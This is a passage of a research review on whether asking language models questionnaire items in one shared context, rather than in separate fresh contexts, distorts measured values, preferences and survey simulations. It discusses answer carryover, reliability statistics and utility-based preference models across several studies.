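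The similarity of two questions' directions predicted their coupling. Armstrong chose the layer using half the entities in each test set and made the predictions on the other half. Across the 22 models, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, where 1 means both measures rank the pairs of questions in the same order. Similar wording could explain part of this correlation. After Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the question texts and of the model's states before answering, the correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.68.

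The prediction tended to be better in larger models. The average correlation was 0.75 for questions that a model answered almost with certainty and 0.53 for those where its probability was below 90%. The method would be most useful for the less certain answers, because they are the most likely to change in an actual questionnaire, but it predicts them less well.

The commitment directions of different questions also share a component. Armstrong averaged them into a single direction for each model, then replaced the model's activity along that direction with its average value on ordinary text. He did this at every token across a band of layers. Measured over all pairs, at most 15% of the coupling remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left 75–106% of it in the instruction-tuned models, so the effect of the first answer depends on the shared direction specifically.

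But removing the direction can also change answers to questions asked alone, so it doesn't reliably recover fresh-context answers. Even with a refinement that left the first token of the conversation untouched, Qwen3-4B kept its yes-or-no answer on only 66% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B on 60%. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers. Armstrong concludes that the direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

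### Why a system prompt can reverse the effect

The shared direction records the earlier answer, but the second question determines much of its effect. Armstrong added a fixed-size step along the direction and measured how the second answer moved. The step pushed the answer the opposite way for 0–21% of questions in the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and for 14–49% in their instruction-tuned counterparts. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, the share was 96%.

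Attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, carry the effect of the first answer to the second. The system prompt comes before both questions and can change how these heads work. When Armstrong replaced the survey prompt with one that began "You are a helpful assistant", the share of pairs with positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that mattered most under the survey prompt now pushed the second answer in the opposite direction. Commitment directions still predicted the coupling (correlation 0.60), so the model still represented its first answer in a related way but used it differently.

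Armstrong tested six models with both prompts, and only this one showed such a reversal. The share of positive couplings rose from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 33% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the other three it changed by about three percentage points or less. The experiment doesn't show which words in the prompt caused the reversal. But the assistant prompt is closer to asking a model for its own view, so a researcher who applies a result from a survey role to a model's own preferences may get the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

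The evidence has further limits. All the questions have yes/no answers, and Armstrong inserted the first answer instead of letting the model generate it. The models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and have at most 73 billion parameters. Armstrong also switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Calling a tomato a fruit or lawyers overpaid is quite different from choosing between values, and nobody has yet shown that graded value ratings from the largest commercial models follow the same pattern.

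### Whose answer was it?

A model might be influenced by any answer in its context, whoever gave it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested this with 78 moral dilemmas and eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models first judged each dilemma on a seven-point scale between two options. The experimenters then showed each model a position it had not favoured, and described it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI.

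The models were generally more influenced when the experimenters presented the position as the model's own. The dilemma and the planted number were the same in each version, so topic activation and simple copying of the number can't explain the difference. This experiment is the clearest evidence here of a model agreeing with its own earlier answer, and it concerns moral judgements. But the planted answer was to the same dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly an answer to one value question affects the answer to a different one.

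The distance between a planted answer and the model's own answer may matter too. In another experiment, Wang and Koch reminded each model of its real earlier answer and gave it an argument for a different position. When that position was at most two points away, the models moved 30–50% of the distance towards it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7–24%. If distance also weakens the influence of a model's own earlier answers, forced histories with answers the model would never choose could understate the carryover from more plausible ones.

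Showing a model its earlier answer can make it less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. The model then answered again after receiving advice, supposedly from another model. The experimenters either showed it its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the advice contained no recommendation.

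Topic activation can't explain that difference, because the question stayed in the context in both versions. Copying could explain it, since the model only had to repeat the letter a or b. These were also factual questions, where an earlier answer is some evidence about the truth. Wang and Koch found that the effect of distance on moral judgements did not carry over to 17 factual items, so findings about facts may be a poor guide to preferences.

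### Irrelevant sentences matter too

Earlier text can change a model's choice even if it contains neither the model's own answer nor anything useful for choosing. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to fill the blank with "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender. In some versions, they added an earlier sentence about the customer, with a feminine or masculine pronoun. In others, they added an unrelated sentence without a pronoun, such as "The sky is blue."

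The customer's pronoun is not evidence of the mechanic's gender, yet all five models tended to choose a pronoun of the same gender for the mechanic. Feminine pronouns had a larger effect than masculine ones. The unrelated sentences also shifted the choices, but less than the pronoun sentences did in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. A filler item in a questionnaire may therefore not be neutral, and a researcher who uses one should measure its effect too.

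Context also changed what the models' choices correlated with. Without an earlier sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with human stereotypes about the person's role. When a sentence with a pronoun came first, only Llama's choices still correlated significantly, and only after a masculine pronoun. A value score that correlates with an outside measure in fresh contexts might similarly lose that correlation when the questions share one context.

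Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the models did more than shift towards the pronoun they had just read. They report a deeper dependence on context in 19–52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. This figure needs an independent check, because the formula in their appendix estimates how often two pronouns match by multiplying their separate probabilities. Kang warns that doing this with separately measured probabilities assumes the answers are independent. The simpler finding, that the extra sentence shifts the choices, doesn't rely on that formula.

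A pronoun task can show that irrelevant text influences a choice, but it can't show how much a preference would move. The models were choosing between two words with no good reason for either, rather than stating preferences or playing a role. Such a choice may be easier to influence than a firmly held value. The models also made mistakes about whom the missing pronoun referred to: when Kumar and colleagues asked them directly, with two people to choose from, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%. Confusing the mechanic with the customer could lead a model to reuse the customer's pronoun, and most value items leave no room for that kind of mistake.

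## Do consistent answers reveal consistent preferences, or does the shared context create them?

If a model rates honesty highly on ten items in a row, it may hold one view and express it ten times, or it may have answered once and then copied itself. Researchers who ask the items in one context tend to read the agreement as a sign of a stable respondent. Sandhan and colleagues found higher agreement between runs when the history stayed in context, and they call consistent responding a fundamental human trait. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* whether a model resembles a single person within one conversation, so they needed answers from the same conversation.

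Other researchers separate the items to prevent this kind of agreement. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave each item its own prompt so that no item could influence the answer to another. *Written Once, Read Differently* provides a good reason for that precaution, since it measured a coupling between a forced first answer and the next one.

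### How a shared offset makes a questionnaire look reliable

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same ten-item questionnaire many times, and every item measures the same value. The answer to item i in run r is

x_ir = μ_i + u_r + e_ir

Here μ_i is the item value, the model's average answer to item i. The offset u_r shifts every answer in run r by the same amount, and the noise e_ir affects only one answer. Let the offset have variance 0.2 and the noise have variance 0.6.

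In a batch, two answers from the same run share the offset, so their covariance is 0.2. Each answer has a variance of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Across runs, the two answers therefore correlate at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Psychologists usually summarise such correlations with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items in a scale move together. For k items, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

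The variances of the ten items add up to 8. The variance of the total score is 8 plus 0.2 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of items, or 26. Alpha is then 10/9 × (1 − 8/26), or about 0.77, which many researchers would accept as reliable. With forty items, alpha would be 0.93, even though the offset is no larger.

Now the researcher asks each of the same items in a fresh context and combines one answer to each item into a "run". Each call has its own offset, so the answers in a run no longer share a source of variation. The covariances are zero, the total score has a variance of 8, and alpha is zero apart from sampling error. The model and its average answers are the same as before.

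### Why neither number settles the question

An alpha of 0.77 doesn't show where the offset came from. Suppose all items have the same average and variance, and each later answer repeats the first with probability one half and is otherwise independent. Two later answers are both copies in a quarter of the runs, so they correlate at 0.25, the same as in the offset model.

Two runs that begin with an identical prompt can differ only through the tokens sampled along the way, so the model can't pick a different point of view for each run before it writes anything. A point of view that changes from run to run has to reach the later answers through the text already written, whether ratings or reasoning. In that sense, the shared context creates the agreement within a run. It is still disputed whether the model infers a whole outlook from its earlier answers or merely repeats them.

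An alpha of zero in fresh contexts is just as easy to misread. Alpha depends on differences between runs, so it can't detect a preference that is the same in every run. If a model averages 4.5 out of 5 on every honesty item and its answers vary only through independent noise, its alpha is zero even though it clearly favours honesty.

Jones (2024), in *The impact of grid format questions on survey responses*, showed 5,000 adults statements about religion and government, either together in a grid or on separate screens. Alpha for six items was 0.75 on separate screens and not significantly different in a grid. People keep their opinions from one screen to the next, and those opinions differ from person to person. Fresh calls to one model under one prompt lack these differences between respondents.

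Reverse-worded items can reveal some kinds of false agreement. Suppose five of the ten items are reversed, and the offset is a habit of choosing high numbers. Once the researcher flips the reversed answers, the offset cancels out of the total, as the tendency to agree does in Meyer and colleagues' model. The variance of the total falls to 6, while the item variances still add up to 8, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 8/6), or about −0.37. If the offset instead shifts answers towards honesty, the flipped answers shift in the same direction as the others, and alpha stays at 0.77.

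Reversed items can therefore show that a model is agreeing regardless of content or copying its earlier number, but not that it is making later answers agree in meaning with its first. Reversed items may also change how respondents answer. In an unplanned analysis, Jones found a nearly linear relationship between the number of reversed items people had already seen and how often they gave the same answer throughout.

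### A shared context without a coherent respondent

Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items of a revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, three for each of 19 values, into one prompt. As in the PVQ-40, the model rates how much it resembles each person described, here from 1 to 6. In Schwartz's theory of basic values, the 19 values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and seeking variety, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict.

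The researchers compared each model's correlations between values with those of 53,472 people. They drew a map for each, in which strongly correlated values lie close together, aligned the two maps and added up the squared distances between corresponding values. A smaller total means a closer match. These are the results at temperature zero for five of the six models:

| Model | Basic instructions | Assigned a name | Assigned a value |
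|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Given basic instructions that assigned no role, the models tended either to give almost the same answers in every run or to contradict themselves on items about the same value. Putting all 57 items in one context wasn't enough to produce a human-like pattern. Telling the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", produced the closest match to the human pattern.

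Given that instruction, the models rated the assigned value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values opposite lowest. A uniform offset can't produce this pattern, because it would raise every score equally. The models had evidently learned which values tend to go together in people. But the differences between runs came from the roles the researchers assigned, so the result doesn't show that any model holds those values itself. Rozen and colleagues likewise conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with one coherent set of priorities.

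They also presented the items one after another to the two Llama models. Neither method was consistently closer to the human pattern. With an assigned value, for instance, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14 when it received the items in sequence and 0.10 when it received them all at once. (In both models, the sequential figures are identical at both temperatures for three of the four role prompts, so the table may contain an error.) The study has no fresh-context condition, so it can't show how much of the pattern depends on the items sharing a context.

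### Separate items with a shared persona

Serapio-García and colleagues found strong agreement between answers to items that never shared a context. They gave 18 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, a 44-item one, and 11 related tests. For each item, they recorded the rating to which the model gave the highest probability.

To create differences between "respondents", the researchers combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response scale into 1,250 prompt profiles, and used each profile for all 419 items. The biographies contain ordinary details, such as a liking for remodelling homes. The models had to answer in a way that matched these biographies, so the results concern assigned roles.

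In the offset model, u now belongs to a prompt profile instead of a run. If a biography makes the model slightly more outgoing, it can do so in each of 60 separate calls about extraversion. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B had average reliability in the mid to high 0.90s, and it can't have copied its earlier answers because they weren't in its context. Its base model, PaLM 62B, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.

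The two personality questionnaires also agreed with each other. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. This was only 0.48 higher than the average correlation between different traits, which was therefore about 0.42 in absolute terms, compared with 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Since Serapio-García and colleagues describe the Big Five as only weakly related in people, these correlations suggest that something influences several traits at once. It could be the biography, the wording of the introduction or the response scale, because all three stay the same within a profile.

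Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) argue in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* that alpha should not be calculated from these profiles because it requires a population of test-takers. They compare one model with many personas to one person taking the test repeatedly while pretending to be different people.

They also tested whether the wording mattered when no persona was assigned. They gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300-item questionnaire using three prompts from earlier studies, each of which presents a single statement. The prompts called for essentially the same judgement, but in most comparisons they produced significantly different trait scores. Reversing the response scale also changed the scores.

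Given this objection, a high alpha doesn't reveal a model's own personality, but it is still informative. When calculated across personas, it shows that a persona description that raises one answer about a trait also raises others, even when the questions are asked in separate calls. A model can therefore keep to an assigned role without seeing its earlier answers, as long as every prompt includes the role.

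### Coherent choices without a role

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's stated preferences are coherent. Each prompt described two possible outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which the model would prefer. The model answered only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers. Each prompt in the main experiment contained only one comparison, so the model answered every question in a fresh context.

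They then tried to explain the choices with a single utility, or strength of preference, for each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from choice to choice around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in 84% of cases. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of the comparisons and checked whether they predicted others. To save calls, they chose many of the pairs as they went along, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons.

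Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, the fit improved with model size. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer and fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. If a model chose at random, 25% of triples would form a cycle. The comparisons took place in separate calls, so copying earlier answers can't explain their consistency. This consistency appears in the average answers, which correspond to μ_i in the questionnaire, and alpha would not have detected it.

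The ranking also stayed similar when the prompt changed. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated highly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. They changed little when the question followed long software-engineering logs, which counts against the idea that a long context by itself disrupts preferences. But the logs contained no earlier preference questions, so this test provides little evidence about whether earlier questions and answers in a questionnaire affect later answers.

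*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The lowest figure for any one model on any one topic was 88.9%.

### Objections to a single utility

Mazeika and colleagues may be mistaking weak preferences for indifference when they interpret order effects. GPT-4o chose option A whether the prompt listed $3,000 or a car first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They treat "always A" as expressing indifference, and count it as a 50–50 preference. But a model with a weak preference and a stronger habit of choosing A would give the same answers. Averaging the two orders makes the utilities predict held-out choices better, but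 it would do so under either explanation.

A coherent ranking also doesn't by itself support conclusions as strong as the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues derive from it, such as GPT-4o trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fit a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b to each group and then calculate which numbers of lives have equal utility. This method can turn small differences in utility into large ratios. If a is 0.5 for both groups, for example, a difference of 1.15 in b produces a ratio of about ten to one, because e^(1.15/0.5) is about 10. The prompt also calls the options "observations" and asks about the state of the world that each one implies, so a model's choice may partly reflect what else it infers about that world.

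Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the assumption that a single ranking underlies a model's choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, people a runaway car might kill, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

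If a language model has one utility per item and its choices vary only through independent noise of the same kind, those choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if the model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than such a utility model could explain in nearly every combination of language model and subject. The inconsistency persisted when they held the wording and order fixed.

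In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model ranks three options x-y-z in a third of calls, y-z-x in another third and z-x-y in the rest. It will then choose x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time.

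This doesn't conflict with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. A model that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time violates the stricter condition without forming a cycle. The two studies also used different models and outcomes. The effective number of rankings varied greatly between models. On the car dilemmas, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

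Chawla and colleagues take these results as a sign that models have plural preferences. The factual questions weaken that interpretation. City populations have only one correct order, yet it took an effective 4.86 rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers. The extra rankings probably reflect patterns in the model's mistakes, and some of the rankings for moral choices may also reflect such patterns. In simulated data, the method also recovered the true rankings less accurately when there were five of them.

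If the rankings are real, calls in fresh contexts should mix several of them and produce some contradictions. In a batch, the first few choices could commit the model to one ranking, so each run would be more consistent than the fresh calls, but different runs would contradict one another. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare batches with fresh calls in this way.

Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a measured preference is correct. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes this point about models that estimate a described person's preferences between flights, rentals and hotel rooms. If no single set of dollar values fits a model's answers to different types of question, at least one type must produce wrong estimates, but a set that fits them all may still misrepresent the person.

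### Predicting other answers and actual choices

A better test would check whether answers from one design predict those from the other. A researcher could estimate the item values from one set of fresh calls, then use them to predict both a second set of fresh calls and the averages from batches in many different orders. The second set is needed because noise limits how accurate any prediction can be.

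For example, suppose the item values have a variance of 0.5 across the questionnaire, and each set contains 20 answers per item. With the variances used earlier, noise adds 0.8/20 = 0.04 to the variance of the fresh averages, so two sets of fresh averages should correlate at 0.5/0.54, or about 0.93. If batching only adds a uniform offset to each run, the batch averages should correlate with the fresh ones just as strongly, because the offset doesn't change the order of the items. A much lower correlation would mean that the shared context had changed the relative importance of the values.

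The researcher should then compare how the items correlate. In fresh contexts, this requires varying the persona, as Serapio-García and colleagues did. If asking the questions together lets a model express a recognisable outlook, the correlations should resemble those from separate calls, with scores for compatible values rising together and scores for conflicting values diverging. If the model is copying its earlier answers, the correlations would instead link items that are close together or have the same answer labels, regardless of what the items mean.

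The last step is to test whether the ratings predict choices in a task. A run's offset can affect the task only if the answers remain in context, where they can also influence the choice. The model should therefore do the task both after the questionnaire and in a separate context, as *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* already does. If the ratings predict choices only when they are in context, the shared context has created the consistency. Ratings that also predict choices in a separate context are much better evidence that the model has the same preference in both.

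None of these studies makes the full comparison, but several have tested whether preferences elicited separately predict other behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. This shows that two ways of asking agree, since the model still only states a choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* added behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, even though the same utilities had predicted held-out choices well.

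Strategic games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from dedicated elicitation tasks and from games in which they had to balance several goals, without instructing them which preferences to have. One preference was strong for every model in the elicitation tasks but substantially weaker in the games, while concern about unequal payoffs was close to zero in both.

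The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) likewise reports that values measured by questionnaires often differ from those that appear in open-ended conversations. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the same concern about surveys of cultural values, where researchers often assume that the results reflect the model and not the design of the evaluation. Asking each question in a fresh context removes one source of artificial consistency, but the resulting preferences may still apply only to the kind of question that produced them.

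## Are batched answers more accurate where there is something to check them against?

Asking survey questions in one context often brings a model's answers closer to those of a group of real people, but it doesn't reliably improve predictions about individuals. Researchers can check both when a model plays a survey respondent, because they know what that person answered. They have no such record for a model's own preferences, so the results below concern assigned roles, apart from one control condition and one experiment that specified no respondent.

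### Closer to the group, no closer to the person

Kreutner and colleagues compared a battery, a sequential questionnaire and fresh contexts on data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Ten models each answered as 7,530 participants, based on details such as age, race, gender, income, ideology and party. For each participant, the models answered 16 questions about how warmly that person felt towards a group, such as Christians or liberals, on a scale from 0 to 100. With three runs per design, the models gave 10.8 million answers in total.

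The study uses two measures of accuracy. The mean absolute error is the average gap, in points, between a predicted rating and the real person's rating. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points by which the predicted ratings would have to move to form the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose two people rate a group at 20 and 80, and the model predicts 80 and 20. The mean absolute error is 60, but the Wasserstein distance is zero, because the model predicted the right set of ratings but assigned them to the wrong people. Kreutner and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance within subgroups of people with the same race, gender and ideology.

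| Model | Individual error: sequential | battery | fresh | Group distance: sequential | battery | fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.23 | 17.67 | 17.87 | 14.18 | 13.56 | 14.73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.68 | 17.67 | 18.29 | 13.88 | 13.68 | 15.21 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.98 | 19.72 | 21.23 | 11.69 | 12.21 | 14.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.29 | 20.34 | 20.05 | 13.75 | 15.59 | 15.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.96 | 21.92 | 19.94 | 16.48 | 17.62 | 16.39 |

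For Llama-3.3-70B, the battery fitted the subgroups about 8% better than fresh contexts did. It lowered individual error by only a fifth of a point on a 100-point scale, and the model's predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.64 in all three designs. The battery had a better group fit than fresh contexts for eight of the ten models, and the sequential questionnaire did for nine. Fresh contexts did best on both measures for Gemma 3 4B, but they barely beat the sequential questionnaire on group fit.

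Phi-4-mini's sequential answers had the best group fit in the experiment, but they correlated less strongly with individuals' ratings (0.48) than its answers in fresh contexts did (0.52).

Llama-3.3-70B improved most on the question about gays and lesbians. With the other questions and answers in context, its ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, where many real people had also placed theirs. That gain could come from a general change in how the model uses the scale, rather than from better predictions of how individuals differ, which would explain why the correlation stayed the same.

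### When a battery exaggerates the differences

Batching did less well in a survey about COVID-19. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,392 South Koreans who had rated 18 true and 18 false claims on a four-point accuracy scale in May 2020. Each prompt described the person's background and attitudes and contained either all 36 claims or one. In a second pair of conditions, the prompt also included data from five other respondents.

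The researchers gave each person a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. "Distribution mismatch" in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real scores.

| Prompt | Distribution mismatch | Average individual error | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, battery | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Profile only, fresh | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
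| With five examples, battery | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| With five examples, fresh | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

Predictions of individuals were more accurate in fresh contexts, both with and without examples. The simulated scores also better reproduced which people were more discerning. With the profile alone, they rose or fell with background variables in the same direction as the real scores for ten of twelve variables in fresh contexts, compared with seven in the battery.

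Without examples, the battery's simulated people separated true claims from false ones more sharply than real respondents did. They gave true claims an average of 3.45 and false ones 1.77, compared with 3.13 and 2.04 for real respondents and 2.98 and 2.01 in fresh contexts. A list that mixes true and false claims may lead the model to compare the items and sort them. The five examples brought the battery's averages much closer to the real ones and gave it the best distribution of the four prompts, but its individual predictions were still worse than those from fresh contexts.

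### Sixty personality items

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models 125 collections of Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as the person who wrote each collection. The models received either all the items in one prompt or one item per prompt. The researchers then compared the resulting trait scores, which run from 1 to 5, with each person's real scores. As a control, they repeated both designs without the posts and asked the models to answer about themselves.

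Accuracy varied by model, trait and design, with no consistent winner. These are some of the average errors:

| Model | Design | Trait | Without posts | With posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Battery | Agreeableness | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | Battery | Extraversion | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 7B | Battery | Neuroticism | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 7B | Fresh | Openness | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | Fresh | Openness | 0.58 | 0.50 |
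| GPT-4 | Fresh | Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The posts reduced errors most in the battery, but the errors there were very large to begin with. Without the posts, Llama's error for agreeableness was 1.33, well above the 0.75 that Di Cursi and colleagues got by drawing scores at random from a general population. The gain therefore shows that the posts corrected an odd default, not that the model uses them better in a battery.

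Gemma had low errors even though it did slightly better without the posts, so its accuracy can't have come from knowing the author. GPT-4 had a similar problem with openness. Its error was 0.50 overall, but about 0.2 for the most open quarter of authors and 1.1 for the least open quarter, as would happen if the model described nearly everyone as open.

### Related questions in one batch

The strongest results in favour of batching come from a method that chooses which questions share a context. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to predict people's answers in four large surveys: the World Values Survey, the US General Social Survey, ANES and British Social Attitudes. The predictions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-4.1, all with reasoning switched off.

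The method first reduces each question to its topic, intent and main entities, and groups similar questions into batches of equal size. It then adds some of the person's real answers to other questions as references. Each batch runs from easy questions to hard ones, and a question counts as easy if it closely resembles one of the references. The model's earlier predictions remain in the context when it answers the harder questions.

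Li and colleagues tested every combination of survey and model with one, two or three references per question, giving 48 comparisons with single-question prompts. Batching raised the share of exactly correct answers in 46 of them and reduced the average distance from the correct option in all 48. On the World Values Survey with one reference per question, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 50.6% to 54.3% correct. The two exceptions were both on the General Social Survey. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 55.3% to 53.7% with three references per question, and Qwen3.7-Max fell from 55.8% to 55.2% with two.

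On the World Values Survey, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was most accurate with around 8 to 16 questions per batch. Its accuracy levelled off or fell slightly with larger batches, but every batch size that Li and colleagues tried on this survey beat asking questions one at a time. Grouping was the most important part of the method. When the researchers removed one part at a time, accuracy fell most with random batches, less with a random order, and least when the method grouped questions by their raw wording.

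These comparisons don't show that the model's own earlier answers helped. The questions in a batch share their references, so with one reference per question, the model can read 16 of the person's real answers before each prediction in a batch of 16, but only one in a single-question prompt. Extra references seem to help without batching too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on single questions rose from 50.6% with one reference to 52.6% with three, although the groups of respondents may have differed.

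Random grouping also makes the shared references less relevant, and the random-order test shuffled the references along with the questions. A fairer control would ask each question in a fresh context with all of the batch's references. If batching had no advantage over this control, its gain would have come from the real answers.

### Real answers carry information that invented ones lack

Li and colleagues give the example of a person's religiousness, which may help predict their view of same-sex marriage. Suppose that half the people with a certain profile call religion very important. Of these, 80% oppose same-sex marriage, compared with 30% of the rest, so 55% oppose it overall. (The figures are invented.)

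From the profile alone, the best guess is that the person opposes same-sex marriage, which is right 55% of the time. If the prompt also includes the person's real answer about religion, the model can guess "oppose" for religious people and "support" for the others. Those guesses are right for 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 75% overall.

Now suppose the model has to invent the answer about religion and picks either option with equal probability. It then guesses "oppose" in half the cases, where it is right 55% of the time, and "support" in the other half, where it is right 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 50%, lower than without the invented answer. The invented answer came from the same profile, so it adds no information about the person. Writing it down may help a model use information already in the prompt, as an intermediate step in reasoning does, but it can't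 replace a real answer.

Invented answers can still make a simulated population more realistic. If the model gives both answers in one context and draws each pair with the right probability, it produces the right number of religious opponents and non-religious supporters, even though it often assigns the answers to the wrong people. Separate calls with the same profile would give the right totals for each question but lose the correlation between the answers.

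Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found this trade-off in two models they had trained on survey data. One survey had 21 items on human values, and the other had 12 on teachers' confidence in their work. They compared a version that answered each question separately with one that answered the questions in a fixed order, with its earlier answers in context.

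The sequential version was much better at reproducing how consistently people answer related items. On the values survey, for countries absent from the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's average error in Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.089 with the sequential version and 0.493 with separate questions. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, the sequential version was worse at matching how often people chose each answer to individual questions. It matched the combinations of answers people gave better in all six comparisons on the teacher survey, but worse in all six on the values survey.

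Huang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of model. A model trained on complete questionnaires, in random question order, generated many simulated respondents. They selected among these respondents so that how often each answer appeared overall agreed with the single-question model. This gave the most accurate combinations of answers in all 12 comparisons, usually without losing accuracy on individual questions. It works because the models had learned from human data how often people give each answer and which answers go together.

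In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had models answer 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey in sequence. The models were given no description of a person, so they had only their own earlier answers to build on, which were summarized before each new question. The researchers generated 100,000 questionnaires per model, or 500 for GPT-4, and trained a classifier to tell them from real ones. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

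That test is strict because small errors on many questions add up, but it had no fresh-context condition. It is useful here because it contrasts with an earlier study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted one ANES answer fairly well from the same person's real answers to the other questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models generate complete ANES questionnaires from their own answers, the classifier identified them at least 99% of the time. Predicting one missing answer from a real person's other answers therefore doesn't show that a model can invent a realistic person one answer at a time.

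### From simulated people to the model itself

When a model plays a person, including one of that person's earlier real answers helps because the prompt describes the person incompletely. When the target is the model's own answer, the model and the shared prompt already determine the probability of each response, so an earlier answer drawn from those probabilities adds no information about them. It can still change the next answer, so keeping earlier answers in the context may contaminate a measurement of the model, even though it makes a simulated person more coherent.

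Similarity to real people can't replace the missing answer key. In the control condition of the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, for example, Gemma's answers about itself came close to many authors' scores without describing any of those authors.

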